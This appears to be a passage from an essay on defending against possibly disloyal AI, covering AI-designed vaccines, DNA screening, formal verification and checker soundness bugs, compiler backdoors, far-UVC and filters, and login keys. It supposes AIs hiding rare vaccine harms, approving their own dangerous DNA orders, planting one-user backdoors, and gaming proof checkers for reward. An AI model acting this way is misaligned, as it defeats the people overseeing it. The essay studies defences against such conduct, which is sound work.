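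In June 2022, after a phase 3 trial with about 4,000 adults, South Korea approved SKYCovione, a COVID-19 vaccine based on a protein particle that University of Washington scientists had designed on computers. The scientists used older methods than today's generative AI, but regulators could judge the vaccine by its effects without having to trust the software.

### What the tests can miss

Laboratory and animal tests catch many of the likely failures, such as a protein that falls apart or produces no useful antibodies. Human trials can catch harms that animal tests miss, though sometimes only by seriously injuring volunteers. In 2006, six volunteers in London suffered organ failure after receiving TGN1412, an antibody that had seemed safe in monkeys.

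Rare harms are harder to detect. If 20,000 people receive a vaccine in a trial and it seriously harms one in 1,000, researchers should see about 20 cases. If it harms one in 100,000, the chance of seeing even one case is about 18%, yet vaccinating a billion people would harm about 10,000 of them. Regulators confirmed that Johnson & Johnson's COVID-19 vaccine could cause a rare clotting disorder only after millions of people had received it.

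Some harms appear late or only under certain conditions. The Philippines gave the dengue vaccine Dengvaxia to more than 800,000 children before its maker, Sanofi, announced in 2017 that the vaccine could make a later dengue infection more severe in people who had not had dengue before vaccination. A short trial could easily miss this harm, because it appears only after a vaccinated child catches dengue.

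A disloyal AI might look for a harm that was similarly rare, late or conditional. This would probably be much harder than leaving a flaw in software, because the AI would have to predict how people's bodies would react over months or years without first testing the vaccine on thousands of them. An independent laboratory can also confirm that the manufactured protein matches the published design, though this does not reveal everything the protein will do. Nobody has shown that an AI can design a vaccine with such a hidden harm. Doing so would be easier if the AI also chose the animal tests or analyzed the safety reports, so the people running the trial should not leave those jobs to the same AI.

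### Emergency shortcuts

The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international vaccine funder, wants the world to be able to prepare a vaccine for initial authorization and large-scale manufacturing within 100 days of recognizing a pandemic threat. The first COVID-19 vaccine to complete a large trial took 326 days from the release of the virus's genome to authorization. AI could speed up vaccine design, but it cannot make side effects appear sooner. For emergency authorization of the first COVID-19 vaccines, US regulators asked for a median of at least two months of follow-up after the final dose.

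Developers can save time safely by changing only a small part of a product that people have already used widely. In August 2022, US regulators authorized updated COVID-19 boosters based on animal data and human data from earlier versions, before human trials of those exact boosters had reported. The long record of the earlier vaccines made this reasonable. An entirely new protein designed by an AI would have no such record, so regulators who took the same shortcut would rely much more on the AI.

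People might still be right to take a vaccine before it is fully tested, even if the AI that designed it may be disloyal. Suppose a disease will kill 5,000 people in a city of one million before a fully tested vaccine is ready. A rushed vaccine that prevents most of those deaths but kills one recipient in 10,000 would cause at most 100 deaths. This calculation assumes that the testers have not missed a much larger harm. Experience with similar vaccines gives some idea of how large an undetected harm might be if the designer is honest, but it is a poor guide to what a disloyal AI might do. Vaccinating people in stages would limit harms that appear quickly, and using vaccines from two unrelated designers would keep a single flaw from reaching everyone.

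### The gatekeeper and the designer

A company that relies on an AI to screen orders may learn almost nothing from the AI's track record. James Diggans of the DNA company Twist Bioscience told Science News that flagged orders for concerning proteins are "an incredibly rare thing". If a company receives one dangerous order every ten years, it could go decades without being able to tell a model that misses 30% of them from one that misses 3%. When the model wrongly clears an order, the company ships the DNA and may never learn of the mistake. The company therefore needs good evidence in advance that the screener is accurate and loyal. Simulated orders, like the planted samples in disease monitoring, can provide some evidence of accuracy but little of loyalty.

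An AI that designs vaccines requires less trust because tests in mice or human volunteers reveal its ordinary mistakes. People still rely on the AI to avoid problems that the trials are too small or too short to reveal, and they rely on it more when a vaccine is rushed.

The vaccine designer's own DNA orders must also pass screening. A vaccine often contains part of the virus it protects against, so a list-based system may flag a legitimate order. SecureDNA handles this with certificates that let authorized laboratories order particular hazardous sequences. A company might want to let an AI approve these orders instead, since the AI could recognize a harmless vaccine component. But if the same model also designed the sequence, it could label a dangerous sequence as a vaccine and approve its own order.

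## Replacing trust in the AI with checks on its output

When one AI both designs a DNA sequence and approves the order, the company relies entirely on that AI. Some kinds of work don't require this reliance, because a result that took great skill to find can be easy for anyone to check. The cryptographer Matthew Green gives an example in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (Cryptography Engineering, 2026). One attack that Anthropic published breaks a weakened version of HAWK, a digital signature scheme, in a few hours. Anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the secret keys, so nobody needs to know whether the AI that found the attack was honest.

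Most defensive software cannot be checked so simply. A program that works on a million test inputs could still contain a planted flaw that only one input in a trillion sets off. Formal verification covers every input with a mathematical proof that a machine can check.

### Specification, code, proof and checker

Suppose a hospital wants an AI to write a program that sorts its waiting list. Each patient has an urgency score, where 1 is the most urgent, and the program should put the lowest scores first.

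The work begins with a specification, a precise mathematical statement of what the program must do. Here it might be that for any two positions i and j in the output, if i comes before j, the score at i is no higher than the score at j.

The AI then writes the code and a proof that the code meets the specification on every possible list. Suppose the program works in rounds, each time moving the lowest remaining score to the end of a finished section. The proof might show that the finished section is in order before the first round, because it is empty, and that no round can put it out of order. The whole list is therefore in order at the end, however many patients it has.

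Finally, a checker confirms that every step of the proof follows from the earlier ones by a fixed set of rules. In proof assistants such as Lean and Rocq, this checker is a small component called the kernel. The rest of the proof assistant is complex, but *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026) explains that it does not need to be trusted, because the kernel will reject an invalid proof wherever it came from. For the same reason, the AI does not need to be trusted either. Even if it were unreliable, hijacked or secretly hostile, an invalid proof would only waste the hospital's time.

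The trusted base therefore contains the specification and the checker, but not the AI, the code or the proof. This is the same approach as the office's go-between program, on a much larger scale. Some tools have a larger trusted base. Dafny, a language that many of the experiments below use, uses a separate solver to find much of the proof automatically, so its users have to trust both the solver and the program that turns their code into mathematical questions.

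These checks don't help with a job that nobody can specify. A hospital can prove that its go-between program never unblocks an address, but it can't prove that there is no intruder on the network, because it has no mathematical definition of that condition.

### The sorting program that loses patients

The hospital's specification has a serious mistake. A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list will pass, because an empty list has no two scores in the wrong order. The proof that this program meets the specification is valid, and the checker correctly accepts it. An AI could write this program without bad intentions, since it is the easiest one to prove correct.

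The specification also has to require that every score occur exactly as many times in the output as in the input. If it required only that every score in one list appear somewhere in the other, the input 3, 1, 3 could still come back as 1, 3, and one patient would be lost. With the stricter requirement, the only acceptable output is 1, 3, 3.

Even this doesn't cover how long the program takes. *AxDafny* (2026) describes a system that produced verified solutions to 52 of 100 medium-difficulty programming problems. When the researchers translated the 52 programs into Python and ran them on the original tests, only six passed. Of the rest, 44 ran out of time and two ran out of memory. Also, if the hospital's list includes names, two patients with the same score could still swap places, and the one who arrived later would be seen first.

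Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, measured how often a "verified" label guarantees little about a program. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to reproduce a published system in which an AI writes programs in Dafny, and tested it on a standard set of simple coding problems. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the results. But 94.7% of the accepted programs included no formal guarantee about their output, and only 1.9% included one that referred to the separate specification. The programs were not necessarily wrong. The original system did not require such guarantees, and Dafny had checked other properties, such as that the programs would eventually stop. Still, a buyer who saw "99.1% verified" would probably assume that much more had been checked.

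Vempaty and colleagues also built a system that always ties the proof to a specification, but the AI writes the specification too. Between 11% and 15% of the system's verified programs still failed hidden tests. They illustrate how this can happen with a program that should return the largest number in a list. If the specification requires only that the answer not be negative, a program that always returns 0 will pass verification, even though it gives the wrong answer for the list 5, 3, 7.

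If the AI writes the specification, the code and the proof, the checker confirms only that the three agree. Somebody else has to confirm that the specification is what the hospital wanted. One useful test is to write deliberately bad programs, such as one that returns an empty list, and see whether the specification rules them out. The test catches only mistakes that somebody thought of, but it doesn't require reading the proof.

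### What AI has verified so far

AI has become much better at writing proofs. DafnyBench tests whether models can restore missing hints so that Dafny can complete a proof. The best result was originally about 68%. A later result is sometimes reported as 96%, but *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) explains that this figure counts a problem as solved if any of the models solved it. The best single model reached about 89%.

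Writing a verified program from a specification is harder. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) found success rates from 27% in Lean to 82% in Dafny, mostly on tasks that need fewer than 100 lines of code. Those results are more than a year old, but Vempaty and colleagues' system succeeded in only 7.8% of attempts on a newer, harder benchmark, which requires a system to get everything right from the specification to the finished program. The newer benchmark's creators had reported 5.5% for GPT-5.5, though under different conditions.

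These figures describe AI working alone on a fixed budget. AI has done far more with experts directing it. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, used Claude agents to verify xv6, a small operating system that MIT uses for teaching. Its kernel, the part that controls the hardware and keeps programs apart, has 6,657 lines of code. The proof has about 1.6 million lines, or 240 for each line of the kernel. The project took 102 days and found 11 bugs in xv6, some of which could crash it.

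Rocq had checked the proof, so Kaashoek and Zeldovich did not have to read it, but they still had to decide what to prove. Their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper. One of their theorems is that if a user types a command to print "hello world", the system will print exactly that or one of a few listed errors. Another part guarantees that the kernel stays intact even if the user runs an unverified program in its sandbox, a restricted environment for untrusted programs. This may be the most valuable part for a defender, because it limits what a hostile program can do without anyone having to inspect the program.

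The proof shows only that the system will never do something forbidden, not that it will keep making progress. It also does not rule out secret data leaking from one program to another. Earlier proofs for seL4, another small kernel, do cover the flow of information between programs, according to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026). But seL4 took a team of specialists several years. Both kernels are also tiny next to Linux, which has tens of millions of lines, compared with roughly 10,000 for seL4.

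Companies are beginning to apply the same methods to code already in use. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero, 2026) describes tools that convert cryptographic code from the programming language Rust into Lean, where AI systems complete the proofs. The conversion tools must also be trusted, because if they introduced an error, the proof would be about a slightly different program from the one customers run.

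### The lattice cryptography proofs

These proofs can become very large. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that Claude produced a complete machine-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days, with 13 million lines of Lean and 29,500 intermediate theorems. No person could read that much closely enough to trust it, but nobody has to because the kernel checks the proof.

In November 2026 Anthropic released four papers with proofs in Lean about lattice cryptography, a leading method of protecting data against future quantum computers. These results bear directly on defense, unlike Fermat's theorem. The most prominent is a quantum attack on some problems that use structured lattices, the kind used in several US encryption standards. Other results strengthen the case that unstructured lattices are secure.

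Machine-checking the proof could not establish whether the standards were still safe, which was what governments and companies most wanted to know. The proof covers how the computation needed for the attack grows as one dimension of the lattice gets larger. The standards keep that dimension fixed at 256 and increase security in another way, so a panel of cryptographers had to estimate how much computation an attack on the real systems would take. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concluded that the attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations even against the weakest versions, vastly more than earlier attacks need. The panel expected the attack to improve and recommended continuing the move to quantum-resistant encryption.

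The computer scientist Richard DeMillo adds, in Number 10's *AI Math Breakthroughs and the Reality of Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026), that a formally correct proof may not match every claim in the published paper. Green made a similar point about Anthropic's earlier results, saying that a Lean proof depends heavily on how the theorem is phrased and that checking the phrasing often takes an expert. This is a much harder version of the sorting problem, because almost anyone can see why an empty list is the wrong answer, but very few people can tell whether a theorem about lattices matches its title.

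### Rewriting old code in safer languages

Most existing software has no specification, and writing one for a 20-year-old billing system could take longer than replacing it. Defenders can still use weaker checks that rule out some flaws without proving that the whole program is correct.

One option is to translate old programs from C and C++ into a language such as Rust. C and C++ allow a program to read or write the wrong part of memory, as mruby did. Rust's compiler rejects most code that could do this, whether a person or an AI wrote it. In 2024 DARPA started a program called TRACTOR (Translating All C to Rust) to automate the work with AI and other tools. In December 2025 the Microsoft engineer Galen Hunt set a goal of removing every line of C and C++ from the company's code by 2030. He then clarified that this was a research project and that Microsoft was not rewriting Windows.

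When an untrusted AI rewrites software in Rust, the compiler provides a useful but limited check on the result. Programmers can mark sections of Rust code as "unsafe", which turns off some of the compiler's protections, and an AI that cannot satisfy the compiler may do this often. The marked sections are easy to find, so a reviewer can concentrate on them. The compiler also has a few known gaps.

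A bigger limitation is that a memory-safe program can still do the wrong thing. If the AI leaves out a password check, the Rust code will still compile. The company can run the old and new programs on the same inputs and compare the results, which catches most accidental errors. But a disloyal AI could make the new program behave differently for just one username, and random tests would almost certainly miss it.

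Companies can also get much of the benefit of memory-safe languages without translating their old code. Google found that memory-safety flaws fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024, mainly because its developers wrote new code in these languages. The old code remained, but engineers kept finding and fixing its flaws.

### Does the program match its source code?

Reviewing source code is little use if the program people run wasn't built from that code. Reproducible builds address this by ensuring that the same source code always compiles to exactly the same file. Independent groups can then build the program themselves and compare their files with the official release. If an AI that controlled the release server changed the program, its file would no longer match theirs.

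The XZ Utils backdoor shows a limit of this check. The attacker put a malicious build script in the archive of source code that Linux distributors downloaded, but not in the project's public repository. Anyone who rebuilt the program from that archive would have got the same backdoored file. To find the script, someone had to compare the archive with the repository. If the attacker had put everything in the repository, only a code review could have caught the backdoor.

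Ken Thompson's compiler attack is harder to find because the source code is clean. When his corrupted compiler compiles the login program, it adds a secret password. When it compiles a new version of the compiler, it adds the code that makes both changes. A reproducible build wouldn't reveal the attack if everybody started with the same corrupted compiler.

David A. Wheeler worked out a countermeasure, called diverse double-compiling, in the 2000s. It uses a second compiler that has nothing to do with the first:

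1. Compile the suspect compiler's source code with the unrelated compiler. This gives a new copy of the suspect compiler, which works the same way but has different machine code.
2. Use the new copy to compile the same source code again.
3. Compare the result with the suspect compiler, which should have been built from that source by an earlier copy of itself.

If the suspect compiler has not been corrupted and the build is reproducible, the two files will be identical. If it contains Thompson's backdoor, they will differ, because the second, unrelated compiler did not pass the backdoor on. The second compiler doesn't have to be trustworthy, as long as it is not corrupted in the same way. Wheeler used the method on GCC, one of the most widely used compilers.

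AI could reduce the work this check takes by writing the second compiler from scratch. But if the same AI had written or modified both compilers, they would no longer be unrelated, so a matching result would prove much less. The method also cannot find a backdoor that is visible in the source.

Kaashoek and Zeldovich avoided this problem by proving their theorems about the finished machine code instead of the C source, so a corrupted compiler could not have added a flaw that the theorems rule out. Their proof checker is still a compiled program, however. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) argue that this chain never ends, because anyone who trusts a Lean proof also trusts the kernel, the compiler that built the kernel and the operating system underneath. That is true, but some links are easier to check than others. A few engineers could compare two compilers, but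 nobody could realistically check 1.6 million lines of proof by reading them.

### Could an AI fool the checker?

In the comments on Kokotajlo's post, Thane Ruthenis objected that a superintelligence would exploit bugs in the proof checkers. Ruthenis added that the AI could also exploit bugs in human minds, so that people misunderstand what its mathematically verified tools do.

There is now a real example of the first half of this objection. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem about sequences of whole numbers. Lean accepted it because the kernel failed to check one part of an unusual definition, which made it possible to prove any statement, including false ones. The developers released a fix within an hour of receiving a short demonstration of the bug on July 28.

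The fake proof also passed nanoda, an independent checker written in a different programming language. DeMillo and Lipton blame blind spots that the two checkers shared. But according to the developers' account, which the forum user skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the proof exploited two unrelated bugs, one in Lean's kernel and one in nanoda. The nanoda bug had been public for about a week and already had a fix, so an up-to-date copy would have caught the fake. However, an attacker could combine the kernel bug with some other flaw in an outside checker (Lean 2026, release notes).

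More flaws followed. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a tiny bogus proof that Lean marked as correct because of a mistake in how it cut up pieces of text. This mistake was outside the kernel. The Lean (2026) notes for September's version list three more ways to prove a falsehood, all found by OpenAI's internal models. One bogus proof passed nanoda too. Another worked by overflowing a counter until it corrupted the computer's memory, which required at least 18 gigabytes of free RAM. All three needed deliberately constructed input, so they hardly matter to a mathematician checking her own work, but they matter a great deal to anyone checking an untrusted AI's. Other proof assistants have had such bugs as well, including Isabelle, as its original developer Lawrence Paulson acknowledges in Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*

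Two specialists, Max and Thomas, have bet $256 on whether, within a year, an AI-written Lean proof of an apparently significant result will survive at least 48 hours of expert attention before someone discovers that it is flawed. Max predicts in *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?* that this will happen. He worries especially about training. If a company rewards a model whenever Lean accepts its proof, the model gets the same reward for tricking Lean as for writing a real proof, and it may learn to deceive.

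Thomas also expects more bugs and more cheating but thinks experts would catch them. A trick that gets past the kernel tends to look wrong when checked another way. For example, when someone writes out the strange definition in the Collatz proof as ordinary Lean code, Lean reports an error before the definition reaches the kernel. Experts can also export a suspicious proof as plain data and examine it on a clean machine, where none of the AI's code can run.

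The bet concerns proofs that attract attention, and defensive software may be more exposed to false proofs. Everyone suspected the Collatz disproof because the claim was sensational. A false proof that a hospital's firewall never admits an unauthorized connection would confirm what the hospital already expected, so nobody would spend 48 hours checking it.

Defenders can keep every proof and recheck it whenever someone fixes a bug in the checker, so a fake proof has to pass every later version too. They can also use checkers that have little in common. Kaashoek and Zeldovich have moved their whole xv6 proof from Rocq to Lean, and a trick that depends on a bug in one would probably fail in the other. A second checker is less useful if it is copied from the first. lean4lean, another alternative checker for Lean, had the Collatz bug because its developers had ported that part from the original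 kernel. People are also building checkers that come with proofs of their own correctness, such as Candle, which Kumar helped write.

A superintelligence might still find a flaw in every available checker, as Ruthenis argues, and fixing bugs cannot rule this out. But it is much harder for an attacker to defeat several small checkers at once with a single proof, which people can keep and re-examine, than to hide a flaw in a million lines of unchecked code.

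### Buterin's endgame

Vitalik Buterin is much more optimistic than Ruthenis. He believes the "endgame" of cybersecurity strongly favors defense because he expects developers to catch their own bugs with AI before release. He also points to better ways of isolating programs from one another and to a long decline in bugs per thousand lines in the most carefully written software, though his figures for that decline come from an AI-generated survey.

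The checker flaws fit his view reasonably well. AI helped find most of them, the developers fixed them quickly, and each fix protects everyone who updates. A kernel is small enough that developers should eventually run out of bugs to fix. The same cannot yet be said of ordinary software, where open-source maintainers had patched only about one in eight of the flaws Anthropic reported to them.

Buterin accepts that some bugs will remain, either because a program is not important enough for anyone to secure properly or because human intentions are complicated and the hard part is working out what people want. He does not think either exception applies to questions like whether an attacker can take full control of "the thing keeping us alive".

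The second exception resembles the other half of Ruthenis's objection, that an AI could exploit human misunderstanding. Buterin is right that "no outsider gains control" is easier to state than most human wishes, but the xv6 theorems cover tampering with the kernel and not leaks, and an attacker who can read an administrator's password may not need to tamper with anything. The gap is harmless here only because Kaashoek and Zeldovich state it openly. If an AI had written the theorem and described it as proof that the system was secure, many customers would have believed it.

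People can protect themselves by keeping specifications short, writing the important ones without the AI's help and asking what each one leaves out. DeMillo and Lipton doubt that the search for omissions ever ends for interesting mathematics. After Euler stated his formula relating the corners, edges and faces of a solid, mathematicians took about a century to settle which solids it applied to. They also object that a proof nobody can read gives people no understanding, only a result of "verified" or "not verified". But a hospital that wants to know whether its firewall works mostly needs that result, and a firewall rule should be easier to define than a polyhedron.

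### What the proof assumes about the chip

A proof about software assumes that the computer executes instructions correctly. Before Kaashoek and Zeldovich could prove anything, they had to describe the processor, memory and disk mathematically. They took most of this description from an official model of RISC-V, an open processor design, and found a bug in that model. If a real chip behaves differently from the corrected model, the theorems may not hold on it.

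Sometimes every chip of a given kind departs from the model. In the Rowhammer attack, a program reads the same rows of a memory chip over and over until the electrical disturbance flips bits in neighboring rows. The program can change the kernel's memory this way without ever writing to it, so it breaks no rule that a proof about software could cover. In 2015 two Google researchers used this to take full control of a Linux computer. Buterin thinks defenders can eliminate this kind of attack, but verifying every line of Linux would not have stopped it. Max cites Rowhammer as a reason never to consider a system completely secure.

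Buterin accepts that hardware will need much higher standards. As a starting point, he mentions IRIS, a project that uses infrared light to look inside finished chips. He also wants factories to design critical components so that others can verify them at each stage, and expects AI to make this easier. But inspecting a chip is much harder than checking a proof, because an inspector cannot simply send copies of the chip to other people and see whether they get the same result.

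The checker is easier to protect from bad hardware than the system it approves. Defenders can run the same check on machines from several manufacturers, including old ones built before the AI existed, and investigate if the results differ. The hospital's firewall, however, has to run on the chip it came with. If that chip has a flaw like Rowhammer, an update may reduce the danger, but the hospital may not replace the hardware for years.

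## Defenses that run without AI

A hospital that relies on an AI-written proof still has to trust its proof checker and its chips. Some protective devices avoid this problem because they contain no AI and often no computer. An air filter cleans the air in a waiting room regardless of what any AI is trying to do, and a network intruder cannot erase an unplugged disk. Such devices come closest to the aim of *d/acc*, which is technology that keeps people safe without assuming that good AIs are in charge.

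### Filters, windows and ultraviolet light

Airborne diseases spread mostly indoors, when people inhale particles that an infected person has breathed out. A building can dilute these particles with outdoor air, catch them in a filter, or use ultraviolet light to inactivate the viruses they carry. Engineers compare these methods by "equivalent air changes per hour". A device that provides five removes live virus as fast as ventilation that supplies five times the room's volume of clean air every hour.

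Opening windows can ventilate a room very well. *Managing infectious aerosols to counter engineered pandemics* (Lerner, Mainelis and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of eight hospitals where open windows and doors gave a median of 28 air changes an hour, more than twice the 12 that mechanical ventilation normally provides in high-risk hospital rooms. But heating the incoming air is expensive in winter, and many newer offices have no windows that open.

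A high-efficiency (HEPA) filter catches 99.97% of particles of the hardest size to catch, but it takes time to clean a room. In a laboratory experiment that Lerner and colleagues describe, one air change removed 85% of the COVID-19 virus particles, and it took seven air changes, or about 35 minutes, to remove 99.97%.

Conventional germicidal lamps can damage skin and eyes, so installers aim them at the air above people's heads. Scientific American's *These UV Devices Could Keep Indoor Air Free of Viruses* reports that such lamps drastically reduced the spread of measles in schools near Philadelphia. But they clean only air that rises to the top of the room. Far-ultraviolet light, or far-UVC, has a shorter wavelength that barely penetrates skin, so it can also clean the air between people. In one test chamber it cut airborne bacteria by 98.4%, equivalent to 184 air changes an hour, according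 to Works in Progress' *Flipping the switch on far-UVC*, whose author works for a nonprofit that studies the technology.

A $500 lamp in an ordinary room would do less. Kaufman (2026), in *Contra Binder on far-UVC and filtration*, simulated a new one in a room of 30 square meters and got a median of about 12 air changes an hour across 25 bacteria and viruses, with a range of 0.4 to 44. An attacker could therefore look for a germ that resists the light. Far-UVC is also weak against bacterial spores, as *Determinants of Microbial Resistance to Far-UVC 222 nm in Healthcare Pathogens* explains, and anthrax spreads through spores.

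Kaufman also compared what each device costs, over 11,000 hours of use, for every air change per hour it provides. He assumed that people would run filters at half speed because of the noise:

| Room | Cheapest filter, half speed | Far-UVC lamp |
|---|---:|---:|
| 30 m², 2.5 m ceiling | $106 | $53 |
| 240 m², 2.5 m ceiling | $848 | $230 |
| 240 m², 6 m ceiling | $2,035 | $316 |

Although the filter at full speed costs the same as the lamp in the small room, it is so loud that people struggle to talk near it and may unplug it. But filters remove smoke and pollen, which ultraviolet light does not, and the lamps can add to indoor pollution by producing ozone. Lerner and colleagues find far-UVC promising, but they recommend upper-room lamps and portable air cleaners for now because of open questions about far-UVC's long-term safety and effectiveness.

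### Results from care homes

Filters that clean the air in a test chamber may not reduce infections in occupied buildings. *High-Efficiency Particulate Air Filters to Prevent Winter Respiratory Infections in Care Homes* (Hay, Brierley and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial in 91 English care homes. Residents with filters in their bedrooms and common rooms averaged 0.99 respiratory infections per winter, compared with 1.04 for residents without them. After adjustment, the reduction was 8%, but the true effect could plausibly be anything from a 36% reduction to a 33% increase. Fifteen filters cost a home about £10,275 over five years.

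The Harvard scientist Joseph Allen said in CIDRAP's *Can air purifiers prevent flu and COVID-19 in nursing homes?* that it was unclear how much the filters actually ran. Staff reported using them nearly every day, but that doesn't show for how many hours. The bedroom filters were also on their quietest setting, which supplied 60 cubic meters of clean air an hour, or only two air changes an hour in a 30-cubic-meter bedroom. Residents may also have caught most infections through touch or at close range, where a filter across the room does little.

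Trials of ultraviolet light have been more encouraging but not conclusive. *Germicidal UV Light and Incidence of Acute Respiratory Infection in Long-Term Care* (Shoubridge, Brass and colleagues, 2025) found 9% fewer infections with conventional ultraviolet lamps in four Australian care homes, a difference that was not statistically significant. A later analysis of the trend over time found a significant 12% reduction. The lamps were in shared spaces such as corridors and dining rooms, but not in bedrooms.

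A Danish far-UVC trial found a much larger effect. In *The potential effectiveness of far-UVC (222 nm) in preventing infections*, Kristensen, Mogensen and colleagues (2026) reported 88% fewer hospital-treated infections in a home with lamps in its common rooms than in homes without lamps. But in a home that also had lamps in the bedrooms, the reduction was only 31% and could have been due to chance. Adding lamps should not reduce protection, so Kristensen and colleagues suspected bias or random variation. The trial was not randomized, it tested each lamp arrangement in only one home, and at least one researcher was affiliated with the lamp's manufacturer.

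A French trial that was due to finish in April 2026 should provide a fairer test. According to its protocol, *Efficacy of ultraviolet germicidal irradiation (UVGI) devices*, researchers put 848 devices in 12 nursing homes and hid filters in some to block the ultraviolet light, so that nobody there could tell which ones worked.

### Buterin's eighteenfold cut

Epidemiologists measure how contagious a disease is by the average number of people one case infects when nobody is immune. For measles, this number is about 12 to 18. An outbreak dies out once protective measures bring the average number of people each case actually infects below one.

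In his response to *AI 2027*, Buterin suggested that cleaner air could cut transmission fourfold, instant testing threefold and stronger immunity 1.5-fold. If these effects multiply, transmission would fall 18-fold, and each measles case would infect between 0.7 and 1 other people. Buterin estimated the total reduction at perhaps 10- to 20-fold and concluded that even measles would stop spreading. His conclusion holds near the top of that range, but after a tenfold cut each measles case would still infect 1.2 to 1.8 people, so the disease would keep spreading.

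Testing is the layer most likely to depend on AI, because AI may have to recognize a new virus before anyone can test for it. Without testing, the other two layers would cut transmission only sixfold. Each measles case would then infect two or three people, and an outbreak would still grow quickly. But a disease that normally infects three people per case, roughly like the original COVID-19 virus, would infect only 0.5 and die out. If Buterin's other two numbers are right, people could stop many pandemics even if every disease-monitoring AI failed.

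Buterin offered all three numbers as rough illustrations, and the fourfold cut from cleaner air looks optimistic. 1Day Sooner and Rethink Priorities' *Air safety to combat global catastrophic biorisks* estimates that ideal equipment in every US public building would reduce transmission by 30% to 75% and cost $120 billion to $420 billion. Buterin's fourfold cut equals a 75% reduction, the top of this range. The middle estimate, 52.5%, is a 2.1-fold cut.

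MRC-IDE's *Blueprint final report* describes a simulation of far-UVC lamps in schools, workplaces and leisure venues. Lamps that were 80% effective and covered 80% of the space did not prevent an epidemic of a COVID-like disease in which each case initially infected an average of 2.5 people, so they must have cut transmission less than 2.5-fold. Targeting the riskiest places still lowered the epidemic's peak by up to about 60%. The lamps prevented epidemics of a flu-like disease in which each case initially infected an average of 1.5 people, even with 60% coverage. With only 10% coverage, they barely changed how many people eventually caught the COVID-like disease.

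The simulation had no lamps in homes, which is part of the difficulty. If a third of all infections happen at home, even perfectly clean air everywhere else can cut transmission by at most two-thirds.

The threefold cut from testing requires people to act on the results. In Buterin's 2042 story, 60% of people follow the rules. If they isolated before infecting anyone and the other 40% changed nothing, isolation would cut transmission 2.5-fold. The masks in the story would increase that reduction, but late test results would shrink it. The 1.5-fold cut from stronger immunity is the hardest to assess, since it depends on a treatment working against viruses nobody has seen yet.

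If each infected person would otherwise infect three others, cleaner air alone would lower that number to about 1.4, using the middle estimate of its effect. The disease would still spread, but much more slowly. One original case would lead to about 35 new cases in the tenth round of infection, instead of 59,000. That could give people time to make a vaccine or hand out respirators.

Reusable respirators could partly replace testing, without any AI. They have a rubber facepiece and replaceable filters, typically cost tens of dollars, and can last for years in storage. US workplace rules rate a well-fitted half-mask as cutting what the wearer inhales to a tenth. If people wore one during half of their exposure, they would inhale 55% as much virus, a roughly 1.8-fold reduction. Combined with the middle estimate for cleaner air, this would lower the reproduction number of the disease that started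 at three to about 0.8. However, multiplying the two reductions assumes that both measures work equally well everywhere. The reduction will be smaller if people have neither air filters nor respirators at home.

### Login keys, backups and manual controls

Computer networks also have defenses that don't need AI. A hardware login key is a small device that proves who its owner is when they sign in. Its response includes the address of the website requesting the login, so a fake login page gets a response that the real site will reject. This works even if an AI wrote a convincing email that led the victim to the fake page. In 2022, attackers tricked three employees of the internet company Cloudflare into typing their passwords into a fake page, but could not log in without the employees' keys. Attackers in the same campaign broke into another company, Twilio. A basic key costs about $30, so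 a hospital with 2,000 employees could buy two for each of them for about $120,000.

A login key does not help if malware is already running on a laptop whose owner has signed in. The hospital could put its most important equipment on a network with no connection to the internet. This makes an attack harder but not impossible. USB drives carried the Stuxnet malware into an Iranian uranium plant whose network was offline, and it damaged about a thousand centrifuges.

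Offline backups limit the damage when an attack succeeds. In 2017, the NotPetya malware wiped nearly all of the servers that managed user accounts at the shipping company Maersk. One server in Ghana survived because a power cut had disconnected it, and Maersk used it to rebuild the network. Companies can get this protection deliberately by keeping a weekly backup on a disk that they unplug. But backups do not undo the theft of files, and if the intruder got in months earlier, the backup may contain the intruder's software too.

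Manual controls can keep essential services running. When hackers cut power to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers in December 2015, workers drove to the substations and switched the power back on by hand within hours.

Buterin mentions the television series *Battlestar Galactica*, in which only ships without networked technology survive a cyberattack. He expects verified software to make networks much safer, so he doesn't accept that disconnection is the best people can do. Until then, it is a useful fallback for equipment that can work without a network. In *d/acc*, he also suggests making equipment owners legally liable if an AI hijacks their equipment to cause a catastrophe, which would give them a reason to pay for such protections.

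### Armoring the sheep or hunting the wolves

Filters and login keys protect possible victims without identifying an attacker, which Buterin calls armoring the sheep. The alternative, hunting the wolves, means finding dangerous people or AIs and stopping them before they act. Buterin was responding partly to discussions of the "vulnerable world hypothesis", the idea that some future technology could make it easy to destroy civilization. People often assume that the only solution is a dominant power that watches everyone.

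Buterin thinks this cannot work in a world without such a power. If one country builds a global surveillance system to protect itself, its rivals may see it as a threat and build their own. Hunting also generally requires far more trust in AI than armor does, because it involves searching huge amounts of private data and acting quickly on the results. An attacker who hijacked a surveillance system could use it to identify everyone who might resist a takeover, which is a much greater danger than an air filter that stops cleaning the air.

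Kokotajlo replied that some threats, like murderers, have to be hunted, and he wanted to decide case by case. His argument is stronger when attackers can try repeatedly. If armor stops 99% of attacks and nobody catches the attacker, there is about a 63% chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds. Police who arrest the attacker after the third attempt prevent the other 97. Buterin's argument is stronger where one layer of armor stops a whole type of attack, as login keys stop attacks that use stolen passwords, or where the defender cannot find the attacker in time.

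Hunting doesn't always require AI or universal surveillance. Kokotajlo favored international regulation of AGI development, which he thought could work even if attack generally beats defense. Another commenter, Noah Weinberger, doubted that a binding treaty was likely while five countries could veto UN Security Council action.

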